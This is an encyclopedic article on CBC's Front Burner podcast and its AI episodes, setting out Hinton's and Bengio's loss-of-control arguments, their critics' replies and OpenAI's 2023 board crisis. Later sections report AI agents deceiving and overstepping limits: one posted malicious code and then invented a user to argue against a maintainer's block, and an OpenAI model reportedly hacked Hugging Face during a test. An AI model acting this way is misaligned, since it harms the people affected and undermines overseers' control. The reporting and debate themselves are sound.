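# CBC's Front Burner podcast and its episodes on artificial intelligence, 2023–2025

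## The programme, its hosts and its AI episodes

*Front Burner* is a news podcast from CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. A new episode comes out every weekday morning, and in most of them a host talks with one guest about one story for about 25 minutes. The programme began in October 2018 and had reached 2,058 episodes by May 2026, roughly 880 hours of audio. It mostly covers Canadian and American politics, wars, housing, crime and pop culture. Artificial intelligence (AI) was an occasional subject that became more pressing after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

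Some AI researchers fear that AI could escape human control. Some journalists and critics think the real problem is the companies and the hype around them. Others care most about the harm AI is already doing and what the Canadian government should do. A general news programme has to decide which of these worries to present to its listeners, and how seriously to take the claim that AI could wipe out humanity.

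### One guest, one story

CBC released a one-minute trailer for *Front Burner* on 19 October 2018, ten days before the first episode. According to Cartt.ca's *CBC’s daily news podcast goes beneath the headlines*, a trade report on the launch, new episodes would appear Monday to Friday at 6 a.m. Eastern, and CBC News promised to ask its questions "from a Canadian point of view". Allemang (2018), in *Guiding us through the hot story of the day*, a profile for McGill University's alumni magazine, described the podcast as an attempt to reach younger people who had given up on television and radio. Episodes ran about 20 minutes then, and most now last between 22 and 28 minutes, with a median of 24.

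In an episode of CBC's *Front Burner*, one host usually interviews one guest. Occasionally there are two guests, and in May 2023 a producer reported from a busy Toronto food bank. In the usual format, if the guest believes that AI threatens humanity, only the host is there to push back, and a guest with the opposite view may appear months later or never. Because a single episode will nearly always lean towards its guest's view, the programme's balance on AI can only be judged across many months of episodes.

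### Jayme Poisson and the guest hosts

The regular host, Jayme Poisson, previously spent eight years at the *Toronto Star*, mostly in investigative reporting, according to a speaker biography from NASH87, a conference for student journalists. She was on the team that won the Michener Award for its work on former Toronto mayor Rob Ford, and she twice won the Sidney Hillman award, for investigations into sexual assault on university campuses and mercury poisoning in Grassy Narrows First Nation.

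She had no broadcasting experience when she started. According to Allemang, her producer shouted "Stop doing that!" into her earpiece because she kept halting interviews in mid-sentence to check the order of events. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, she told Allemang that "technology and power" was one of the subjects she and her team wanted to explore on days without a big breaking story. That is how a reporter would approach technology, and it leads naturally to questions about who owns a technology and who is accountable for it.

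Poisson does not present every episode of *Front Burner*, and she seems to have been away for a good part of 2023. Guest hosts that winter included Jodie Martinson and Daemon Fairless. Alex Panetta, then CBC's Washington correspondent, presented at least four episodes in April and May, and Matthew Amha presented one. Saroja Coelho hosted in June, including the 16 June episode about AI and music. Tamara Khandaker presented several episodes between July and September.

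CBC named Poisson as host in a description of 3 April 2023, and not again until 19 September, when *Front Burner* announced that she "returns" to interview Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Three of that year's five AI episodes fall between those dates. One of them is the interview with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who warned about losing control of AI. CBC did not name the interviewer, so it would be a mistake to assume it was Poisson. Panetta was guest host five days before that interview and again nine days after it, so he may have conducted it. He later took a sabbatical to study AI, and came back as a guest in CBC's *Is AI making you dumb?* (2026).

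### The episodes

Most of the episodes are about generative AI, meaning AI such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, sound or video. Generative AI can also make deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of real people. OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

The gravest fears about AI involve loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control is not always an existential risk, since a company could lose control of one system for an afternoon without lasting damage to humanity. CBC uses the word "existential" in two senses. It refers to the dangers of AI in the description of the Bengio episode. The following month, CBC's description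 of the music episode mentioned "existential questions about songwriting and creativity", which may concern songwriters' sense of purpose but not existential risk.

Canada's main proposal for regulating AI was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the federal government put forward as part of Bill C-27.

Front Burner covered AI before 2023. In late 2022, Will Knight of *WIRED* discussed ChatGPT and the new image-making tools on the episode *AI art and text is getting smarter, what comes next?* The table below starts in 2023 and includes episodes whose main subject was AI, judging by the title and the description CBC publishes with each episode. Titles are in italics. Where the exact title is unconfirmed, the table gives the general subject in plain type.

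| Date | Title or subject | Guest | Guest's occupation | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | *The AI chatbot: friend or foe?* | Chris Stokel-Walker | Technology journalist | Unconfirmed |
| 8 May 2023 | *AI 'godfather' on the tech's global threat* | Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher | Unconfirmed |
| 16 June 2023 | *The Beatles and the future of AI music* | Charlie Harding | Host of the podcast *Switched on Pop* | Saroja Coelho |
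| 31 August 2023 | *ChatGPT in university: useful tool or cheating hack?* | Simon Lewsen | Journalist | Unconfirmed |
| 22 November 2023 | *Chaos at OpenAI: did profit and safety collide?* | Steven Levy | Editor at large, *Wired* | Unconfirmed |
| 8 April 2024 | *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets* | Yuval Abraham | Investigative journalist | Unconfirmed |
| 17 May 2024 | *Can you have a 'real' relationship with an AI?* | Jill Fellows | Philosophy instructor | Unconfirmed |
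| August 2024 | The AI industry and its hype | Paris Marx | Host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* | Unconfirmed |
| 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer | Zeyi Yang | Journalist | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | The AI industry | Karen Hao | Journalist and author | Unconfirmed |
| 14 October 2025 | *Canada's bet on an AI boom* | Murad Hemmadi | Reporter, *The Logic* | Unconfirmed |

The table is complete for 2023. For 2024 and 2025, only the episodes from 8 April to 17 May 2024 and from mid-January to late April 2025 have been checked one by one, so the table probably omits some AI episodes from the rest of those two years.

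The February 2023 episode covered the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. More than a million people had joined the waiting list, and some early testers had reported conversations that reminded them of science fiction about machines coming to life. CBC brought in Stokel-Walker to explain what the software was doing and whether it was as terrifying as it sounded.

By the spring of 2024 the podcast's AI episodes covered a wider range of subjects. On 8 April CBC's *Front Burner* interviewed Abraham about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify people in Gaza as bombing targets, according to his investigation for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. His intelligence sources alleged that Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 potential targets, about 10 per cent of them in error. They also alleged that early in the war the army had accepted an unprecedented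 number of civilian deaths for each target. Israel disputes parts of the investigation. The central allegation concerns what an army decided to do with a machine's output, a different subject from chatbots or machines escaping human control. In the May conversation with Fellows, CBC asked whether a person can have a meaningful relationship with a computer program, and whether anyone should trust a technology company with such a relationship.

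### How much time AI got

A full count is possible for 2023, when the feed for CBC's *Front Burner* had 274 entries. Of these, 29 were trailers, repeats, bonus items or episodes of a spin-off series, and the other 245 were regular episodes. Five of the regular episodes, about 2 per cent, had AI as their main subject. They ran for 125 minutes in total, and the first came out in late February.

Two more episodes could arguably be counted. The 18 July episode covered the Hollywood actors' strike, which was partly about studios wanting to use AI to create new content from actors' likenesses. The 9 August episode covered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to confirm that they are human. Counting both raises the share to just under 3 per cent.

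Five episodes on AI in a year is a respectable number for one technology on a general news programme, though the year's biggest stories got more. The war between Israel and Hamas got 13 episodes between October and the end of December alone, and wildfires in Canada and Hawaii got seven over the year. The Online News Act, a Canadian law that makes technology companies pay for news, got four. Cryptocurrency got three regular episodes, although CBC also made a spin-off series about the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX.

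Four of the five episodes closely followed an event: the launch of the Bing chatbot, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, Paul McCartney's news of a Beatles song finished with AI, and the OpenAI board's decision to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, which CBC's *Front Burner* called on Levy to discuss. The exception, on ChatGPT in universities, drew on an American survey and a magazine article by its guest, and CBC introduced it by remarking that the ChatGPT hype had "died down a bit". A news programme that works this way will tend to cover AI when a company releases a product or fires its chief executive. It has no obvious occasion to cover a danger that builds up slowly, unless somebody famous resigns over it.

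The later figures are too incomplete to show a trend. Two of the 30 regular episodes between 8 April and 17 May 2024 were about AI, but they fell at the start and end of that period, so a slightly different window would give a quite different rate. From mid-January to late April 2025, there was one AI episode, on DeepSeek. 2025 was a Canadian election year, and *Front Burner* had told its audience to expect more Canadian politics.

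### Who did the explaining

Seven of the eleven guests in the table are journalists. Two others, Harding and Marx, host their own podcasts, and Fellows teaches philosophy. The only AI researcher is Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the Mila research institute. None of the guests represented an AI company.

*Front Burner* mostly explains the news by interviewing a reporter who has covered it, and it did the same with AI. In May 2023, the month of the Bengio interview, CBC published 22 regular episodes, and a journalist was the only guest in 15 of them, or 68 per cent. The share for the AI episodes was 64 per cent. This similarity suggests that the producers were following their usual format, not avoiding people with inside knowledge of the technology.

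Still, the producers did not handle every technical subject this way. In 2023 they interviewed working scientists for episodes on microplastics, killer whales, nuclear power, "forever chemicals" and the search for alien life, and doctors for COVID-19. Only one of the eleven AI episodes counted here featured a scientist. The producers probably saw AI mainly as a story about companies, work and culture, for which a technology reporter is the natural guide. But the numbers are small and the table has gaps. Three missing episodes with researchers would change the count to four in fourteen.

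A guest's occupation also doesn't reliably indicate the guest's opinions. Some reporters relay what other people think, while others, such as Hao and Marx, have published their own arguments about the industry at length. Marx had already appeared on the programme in December 2023 to explain Elon Musk's bad year. Hemmadi, the guest on *Canada’s bet on an AI boom*, covers the Canadian technology business for *The Logic*. The producers have since also invited guests from outside newsrooms and laboratories. Tristan Harris, the guest on the 2026 episode *The perils of unregulated AI*, is a technology ethicist and former Google employee who campaigns for checks on the industry.

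### What descriptions leave out

The main evidence for each episode is the description CBC published with it, usually a paragraph giving the news event, a question or two, and the guest's name and job. This is enough to study framing, which here means the question an episode raises through its title, description and choice of guest. For instance, asking whether profit and safety collided at OpenAI assumes that the two might be at odds.

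An episode description does not, however, record what the guest said or how hard the host pressed. The description of the Bengio interview would read the same whether a sceptical question took up ten seconds or ten minutes. CBC also writes titles and descriptions to persuade people to listen, so a title may well be more dramatic than the conversation. A guest's published work is a safer source for their arguments, though people do not always repeat their written views in interviews.

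## The warning that AI could escape human control

In CBC's *The AI chatbot* (2023), the producers asked Chris Stokel-Walker about Microsoft's Bing chatbot with the fear of "AI gone sentient" in mind, meaning AI that has feelings or experiences. Scientists who fear losing control of AI mostly think a dangerous system needs a goal, some means of acting on it, and more skill than the people trying to stop it, but does not need feelings. Yoshua Bengio told the Canadian outlet The Hub in June 2023 that he did not consider GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, dangerous by itself, and that "sentient" was a poorly defined word. The creepy conversations with Bing were therefore weak evidence for his kind of worry, because a chatbot that produces alarming sentences may have no way of acting on them.

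### The episode of 8 May 2023

Ten weeks later, CBC's *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* (2023) took up loss of control directly. It ran for almost 29 minutes, a little long for the programme. The description begins with leading figures in the field warning of "the mortal threats of losing control". It then turns to the three "godfathers" of AI, a nickname for Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize. Hinton and Bengio, "both Canadian", are speaking out about the "economic, ethical and existential risks" of the technology they pioneered. Hinton has just quit Google to do so, and Bengio wants a pause in developing the most powerful systems. CBC then introduces Bengio as the guest, who will explain the near-term dangers and "what it would take" for AI to threaten humanity.

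The title and opening sentence are dramatic, but the rest of the description is more careful. CBC lists existential risk beside economic and ethical risks without ranking them or treating one as a distraction from the others. Near-term dangers come first, and the phrase "what it would take" makes the threat to humanity conditional. CBC did not name LeCun, the third godfather, or mention that he thought his two friends were wrong, so readers learn only that two of the three were worried.

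Hinton would have been the obvious guest, since his resignation was the news. A search for a *Front Burner* interview with him found only the Bengio episode, though he may still have appeared on the show. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a profile of Hinton from late 2023, lists CBC among the broadcasters he had spoken to but does not name a programme. He had received more than a thousand interview requests by then, so the producers may have failed to get him. Another Canadian podcast, The Globe and Mail's *Machines Like Us*, interviewed him in 2025.

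### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, spent his career on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. According to Toronto Life, his change of mind began with AI's electricity use. By one estimate ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour a day, enough for more than 30,000 homes, while a human brain runs on about 12 watts. Hinton tried to design an AI whose way of learning was closer to the brain's. It used less power but worked less well.

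Hinton thought this was because a large digital model can pass what it learns to tens of thousands of other computers, "a kind of hive mind", whereas his brain-like version had to pass on its knowledge slowly, like a teacher with a student. He had believed for about 50 years that the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future. "I suddenly decided I was wrong," he told the magazine. He now expected AI to become smarter than people within perhaps five to 20 years.

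Hinton argued that a smarter machine could turn on people because of the goals they give it. He expects people to let AI systems choose their own steps toward those goals, because that gets results efficiently. He compared this to a general who tells soldiers to defeat the other side but doesn't tell them where to point each gun. He reasoned that having more control helps with nearly any task, so "a natural subgoal for any goal is to get more control". He thinks an off switch would not help much, because a system far smarter than its keepers could talk them out of using it. He asked the interviewer to imagine a world run by two-year-olds, where someone could take power just by promising free candy.

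The point about shared learning is hard to dispute, since computers can readily copy information. The argument about control is weaker. More control may be useful for most goals, but a system could also have learned to leave decisions to people, and we can't tell from usefulness alone which tendency would win. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he also said that people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent. At a conference in Las Vegas that autumn, he admitted that he had no solution and wished AI were more like climate change, where one can at least tell people to stop burning carbon.

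### Bengio's argument, step by step

Bengio published a more formal case in the same month as his CBC interview. His essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* builds up roughly like this:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a computer is possible.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.
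3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Once they understood how to reach human-level learning, they could therefore build a superintelligent system, one smarter than people across the board, that pursued goals on its own.
4. Unless its goals firmly included human well-being, such a system could do catastrophic harm. Bengio's term for it is "potentially rogue".
5. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the right goals, so somebody could build a rogue system as soon as the science allowed it.

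Every step in the argument is about what could happen. Bengio concedes in the essay that a catastrophe is possible but not certain, and he spends much of the rest describing how people might bring one about.

The simplest route is for someone full of hatred to get hold of a sufficiently powerful system and tell it to kill as many people as possible. Nuclear weapons take huge sums and rare expertise, but Bengio feared that a published recipe and cheap hardware would put rogue AI within reach of many more people. ChatGPT's restrictions did not reassure him, because users had found ways around them within a few months.

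Catastrophe could also come by accident, if a company or an army gives a system an ordinary goal and the system settles on a terrible way to achieve it. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to get rid of the humans causing the problem. This isn't a great example, because a machine clever enough to design that virus would presumably know that nobody wanted it. His comparison with corporations works better. Society wants useful products from companies but rewards them for profit, and some companies respond by lobbying for friendlier laws or by polluting and paying the fine. Their managers know what the public wanted but pursue profit anyway, and perhaps a machine could also understand an instruction without caring about its purpose.

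Bengio thought competition made all this worse, because businesses and armies would tend to choose the systems that are most capable and need the least supervision. He proposed banning systems that are more powerful than GPT-4 and could act on their own. The safest AI he could imagine would understand the world scientifically but take no actions in it. He also wrote that no system dangerous enough to escape human control existed yet, and that language models had "little or no agency", although an early program called Auto-GPT had shown how people could turn them into goal-seeking agents.

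Critics called this speculation. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview recorded that autumn, Bengio called the charge "dishonest", since humanity has never died out and there are no past cases to count. He compared regulation to an insurance policy. He is right that a lack of precedents doesn't make a danger imaginary, but it also leaves no good way to estimate the danger's size, and he admitted that putting numbers on it was hard. He also said he preferred "loss of control" to "existential risk", because people could lose control of an AI and suffer for it without dying out.

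### The six-month pause

The pause mentioned in CBC's description came from an open letter that Bengio signed in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the letter. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes its central demand that all AI labs publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, but did not ask for an end to all AI development.

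Bengio's own reasons for signing were mostly more immediate than human extinction. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he worried about disinformation, about power concentrating in a few companies or countries, and about companies dropping their good habits in the rush to compete with ChatGPT. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that progress had sped up unexpectedly. He called it "technically wrong" to say GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from much of what others had written about humanity's long-term future, and argued that harm to people alive today was far more tangible.

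The CBC description puts near-term dangers first, which suited the guest, since Bengio had weighed the risks in much the same way that spring. The order need not mean that the producers were trying to make a frightening subject more respectable.

Bengio saw only a slim hope that the letter calling for a six-month pause would slow the companies down. Thousands of people signed it, but Toronto Life reported that no one halted their work. When critics said six months was too short to matter, Bengio replied that people could say the same of efforts against climate change, where every step still helps. That is a decent argument for trying something, but it doesn't show what the pause would have achieved.

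### LeCun and Mitchell reply

CBC had one guest per episode and did not present the scientific case against Bengio at the time. A sold-out audience in Toronto heard that case six weeks later, on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio and the MIT professor Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun, who worked for Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. The Hub published interviews with all four, recorded before the debate.

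LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe was an engineering problem, much like making jet engines safe. Nobody could have explained in 1930 how to build a reliable turbojet, because nobody had built one. He expected engineers to improve AI gradually, testing weaker systems that they could switch off, and to stop if they could not make it safe. He also did not believe that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said that humans have that urge because they evolved in social hierarchies, and that orangutans, which did not, lack it. He expected good people to outnumber malicious users, be better funded and have more powerful AI.

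LeCun's orangutan comparison doesn't answer Hinton or Bengio, because neither man's warning depends on machines having an instinct for power. Bengio told The Hub that a system with almost any goal has to keep running long enough to achieve it, and that controlling its surroundings, including the people in them, may help. LeCun's argument that people decide what to build is stronger. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous. Whether AI companies would show the same restraint depends on business and politics, and this is where Bengio's worry about competition matters most.

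On stage, Bengio argued that if LeCun was proposing safety solutions, there must be "a problem that needs to be fixed", according to *Munk Debate on AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The argument is clever but not decisive, because aeroplanes also need a lot of safety engineering and nobody concludes that aviation could end humanity.

Mitchell doubted that the machines were anywhere near capable enough. She told The Hub that they were tools with no desires or agency, and that people project minds onto them because they use human language. She had also looked into a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and had lied to the worker about why. She said a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. She thought malicious use was the only plausible route to disaster,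 and believed that society's many layers of protection would keep such a disaster from becoming existential.

Bengio said he would be worried even if smarter-than-human AI were 30 years away rather than three, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change. That answers part of Mitchell's case but is a weaker reply to her point about resilience. Resilience is probably the better objection, because killing everyone or permanently taking control from them is much harder than causing a disaster.

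The debate barely changed the audience's views. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio, reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that 67 per cent supported the motion at the start, and the organisers' final count was 64 per cent. The voting system had broken down in the hall and people had to vote by email, so a shift that small means very little. Bengio also corrected a figure in the post. The odds of 10 to 50 per cent he had mentioned were for the arrival of superhuman AI, not for a catastrophe, and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

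### Hinton and Bengio in 2026

Both men are still worried, and their concern has become more urgent. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him about the chance that AI could exterminate humanity, he called it "significant" without giving a number. He wants AI development to slow down, but he also said people could still do a lot to prevent the worst.

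In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals. At LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, he was working on what he calls Scientist AI, which develops his 2023 idea of an AI that understands but doesn't act. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, noted that critics doubt it would work as well in practice as in theory, or arrive soon enough to matter.

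By September Bengio was saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The article also reported that Canada and Germany had given LawZero C$300 million. The same month he told the UN Security Council that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but kept racing to make them more powerful (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he urged their staff to quit (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026). He can consistently believe that a safe design exists and that the leading companies aren't using it.

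Some of the replies from 2023 are now out of date. Mitchell was right about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, but her correction no longer describes what AI systems can do. Field recounts a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When the person maintaining the software blocked it, the agent made up a user to argue its case. It did this in pursuit of an ordinary goal, without any urge to dominate, which is roughly what Hinton and Bengio had predicted. The agent was still far from a system that could overpower everyone, and LeCun has said that he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks, according to Fortune.

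### A point of no return, or just hype?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone rogue during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Within two days American lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that the singularity had arrived, meaning that AI could now improve itself (Zahn, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). An expert interviewed for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) replied that the breach did not prove this.

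That summer CBC invited Will Douglas Heaven, senior editor for AI at *MIT Technology Review*, and asked him whether a point of no return had come or whether it was "just hype". Heaven had heard the frightening version of the argument from Hinton, whom he had interviewed on stage for the magazine. As with the Bing story, the producers chose a journalist to assess an alarming claim, though in 2026 they also interviewed the campaigner Tristan Harris about unregulated AI.

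It is fair to ask whether Altman was hyping his product, and the critic Paris Marx had made hype his main complaint about the industry. But CBC's two options leave out the most natural reading of the incident, that a company lost control of its models for a while without humanity losing control of its future. OpenAI could still announce what had happened and promise to help investigate it, which would be of little use after a point of no return.

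## The view that companies and hype are the problem

*Front Burner* returned to AI safety six months after the Bengio interview, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. CBC's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), a 22-minute episode with Steven Levy of *Wired* as the guest, came out on 22 November. CBC had moved from the worry in May that people might lose control to machines to the question of which people had control in the first place. It asked why "a board tasked with keeping AI in check" had fired Altman, and "who controls the artificial intelligence that could change our world".

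### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital through a commercial company, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of everything. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares, as OpenAI (2023) noted when announcing Altman's dismissal. According to *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, an investigation for *The New Yorker* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), the board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, or even its survival. This small board could therefore dismiss the head of a company in which Microsoft had just invested $10 billion.

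They did, and it lasted five days. RTÉ's *Timeline*, from Ireland's public broadcaster, gives the sequence:

- **17 November:** The board fires Altman and names Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, loses his board seat and quits.
- **18 November:** The chief operating officer tells staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance".
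- **19 November:** Altman discusses a possible return.
- **20 November:** Microsoft says it has hired Altman and Brockman. Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, replaces Murati. Nearly all the staff threaten to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigns, and some investors look into suing.
- **21 November:** OpenAI announces that Altman will return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had been on the old one.

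The last announcement came the night before CBC published the Levy episode. CBC did not mention Altman's return in the description, probably because the producers wrote it before the news broke.

### Why the board fired Altman

In its episode title, CBC asked whether profit and safety had collided at OpenAI. The only reason the board gave for firing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it hard for the directors to do their job. CBC's suggestion was a guess, though a sensible one given the board's purpose.

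The official review seemed to rule the guess out. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm traced the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had the right to fire him but that his conduct did not require it. But the review had an awkward origin. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI chose Taylor and Summers after close conversations with Altman, who had proposed in a text message to Microsoft's chief executive that "bret handles the investigation".

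Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial in California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes the former director Helen Toner as saying there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also testified that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026).

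Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and other documents for his fellow directors. Farrow and Marantz, who read his memos, report that Sutskever accused Altman of deceiving colleagues about safety procedures. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told it, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

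This testimony can be reconciled with the WilmerHale review, which found a breakdown in trust. The directors seem to have fired Altman because they depended on him to tell them whether products were safe and had stopped believing him, not because a particular product was dangerous. Since the board's main duty was safety, that loss of trust was also a safety problem.

The witnesses' accounts call for caution. Several of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and he rejected their picture of him in court. Murati, who supplied material for Sutskever's memos, testified that Altman had sown "chaos" and sometimes deceived her, but that she had also wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever himself signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

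There is less evidence that profit caused the firing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the company had drifted from research towards products, and that it was dissolving her team when she left. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, said the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in its deals with investors without properly checking what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. The jury never settled the matter. It rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

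Money probably did more to bring Altman back than to get him fired. The board had the legal power to remove him, but Microsoft could offer him and his staff new jobs within three days, and the directors risked being left with almost no employees. CBC's question about who controls AI was better than the one in the title, because in November 2023 the nonprofit board formally controlled OpenAI but could not enforce its most important decision.

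### The bubble and the plateau

On 12 August 2024 the programme turned from one company to the whole industry with CBC's *Is AI a bubble that's about to burst?* (2024), which had the critic Paris Marx as its guest. Technology shares had fallen at the start of the month, and *How The AI Bubble Bursts*, an episode of another podcast, listed CNN and *The Atlantic* among the outlets already asking whether AI was a bubble.

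CBC introduced Marx as someone who had been "warning about this for a long time" and would explain what repeated hype cycles show about an industry that puts shareholders ahead of users. But CBC made the description's strongest claims in its own voice, writing that after nearly two years and billions of dollars, the technology "seems to be plateauing — and it's still not profitable".

The claim that AI is a bubble is separate from the claim that it has plateaued. A bubble means that investors are paying far too much, which they can do even for something that works. A plateau would mean that the technology itself had stopped getting much better. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, was certain that AI was a bubble, but he distinguished bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave nothing, and he put the dotcom bubble in the first group.

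The financial worry was reasonable. A sceptic interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, complained that the big technology companies talked constantly about AI but would not say how much they were making or losing on it. The sceptic could consistently find only that AI was very expensive.

Investors were still confident in May 2026, when Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all planning to sell shares to the public. Anyone who took the 2024 episode's title as a forecast and sold would have missed an enormous rise. But high prices don't rule out a bubble, since every bubble has high prices until it bursts. Farrow and Marantz describe OpenAI as burning cash faster than almost any startup in history, with partners who have borrowed vast sums. Altman told reporters in 2025 that someone was "going to lose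 a phenomenal amount of money". Marx may still be right about the finances, although "about to burst" was wrong.

The claim that AI had plateaued has held up much worse. It was understandable in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI had gone more than a year without a numbered successor to GPT-4. But two years later AI agents were capable of the Hugging Face break-in and of inventing a user in the British safety test, so the newer systems differ from 2024 chatbots in more than their marketing.

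CBC's *Will AI agents take over the workplace?*, from 17 February 2026, was about AI systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. It began with a viral essay by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI writing company, who said AI now "does my job better than I do". It also cited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI could replace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. CBC asked its guest, Will Douglas Heaven, whether something big was about to happen or whether this was "another way to build hype amid fears of a bubble". CBC still suspected hype, as it had in 2024, but it no longer suggested that the technology had stalled. Its new worry was that AI might work well enough to take people's jobs.

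### DeepSeek and the price of AI

CBC's *DeepSeek and China’s AI power move* (2025) came out on 30 January, days after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled ChatGPT and went almost straight to the top of the app charts. The guest was Zeyi Yang, a senior writer at *WIRED*. CBC wrote that DeepSeek had built its model "really cheap", which cast doubt on the idea that developing AI takes endless chips, data centres and money.

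DeepSeek's R1 was evidence against the view that the technology had plateaued, but it gave people worried about a bubble a new argument. If a small company could match a leading model for much less money, the firms that had spent billions might never earn it back. Investors seem to have noticed this risk. *Should we be concerned about DeepSeek A.I.?* (2025), an episode of the rival Canadian podcast The Big Story, described a "huge market meltdown" that Monday.

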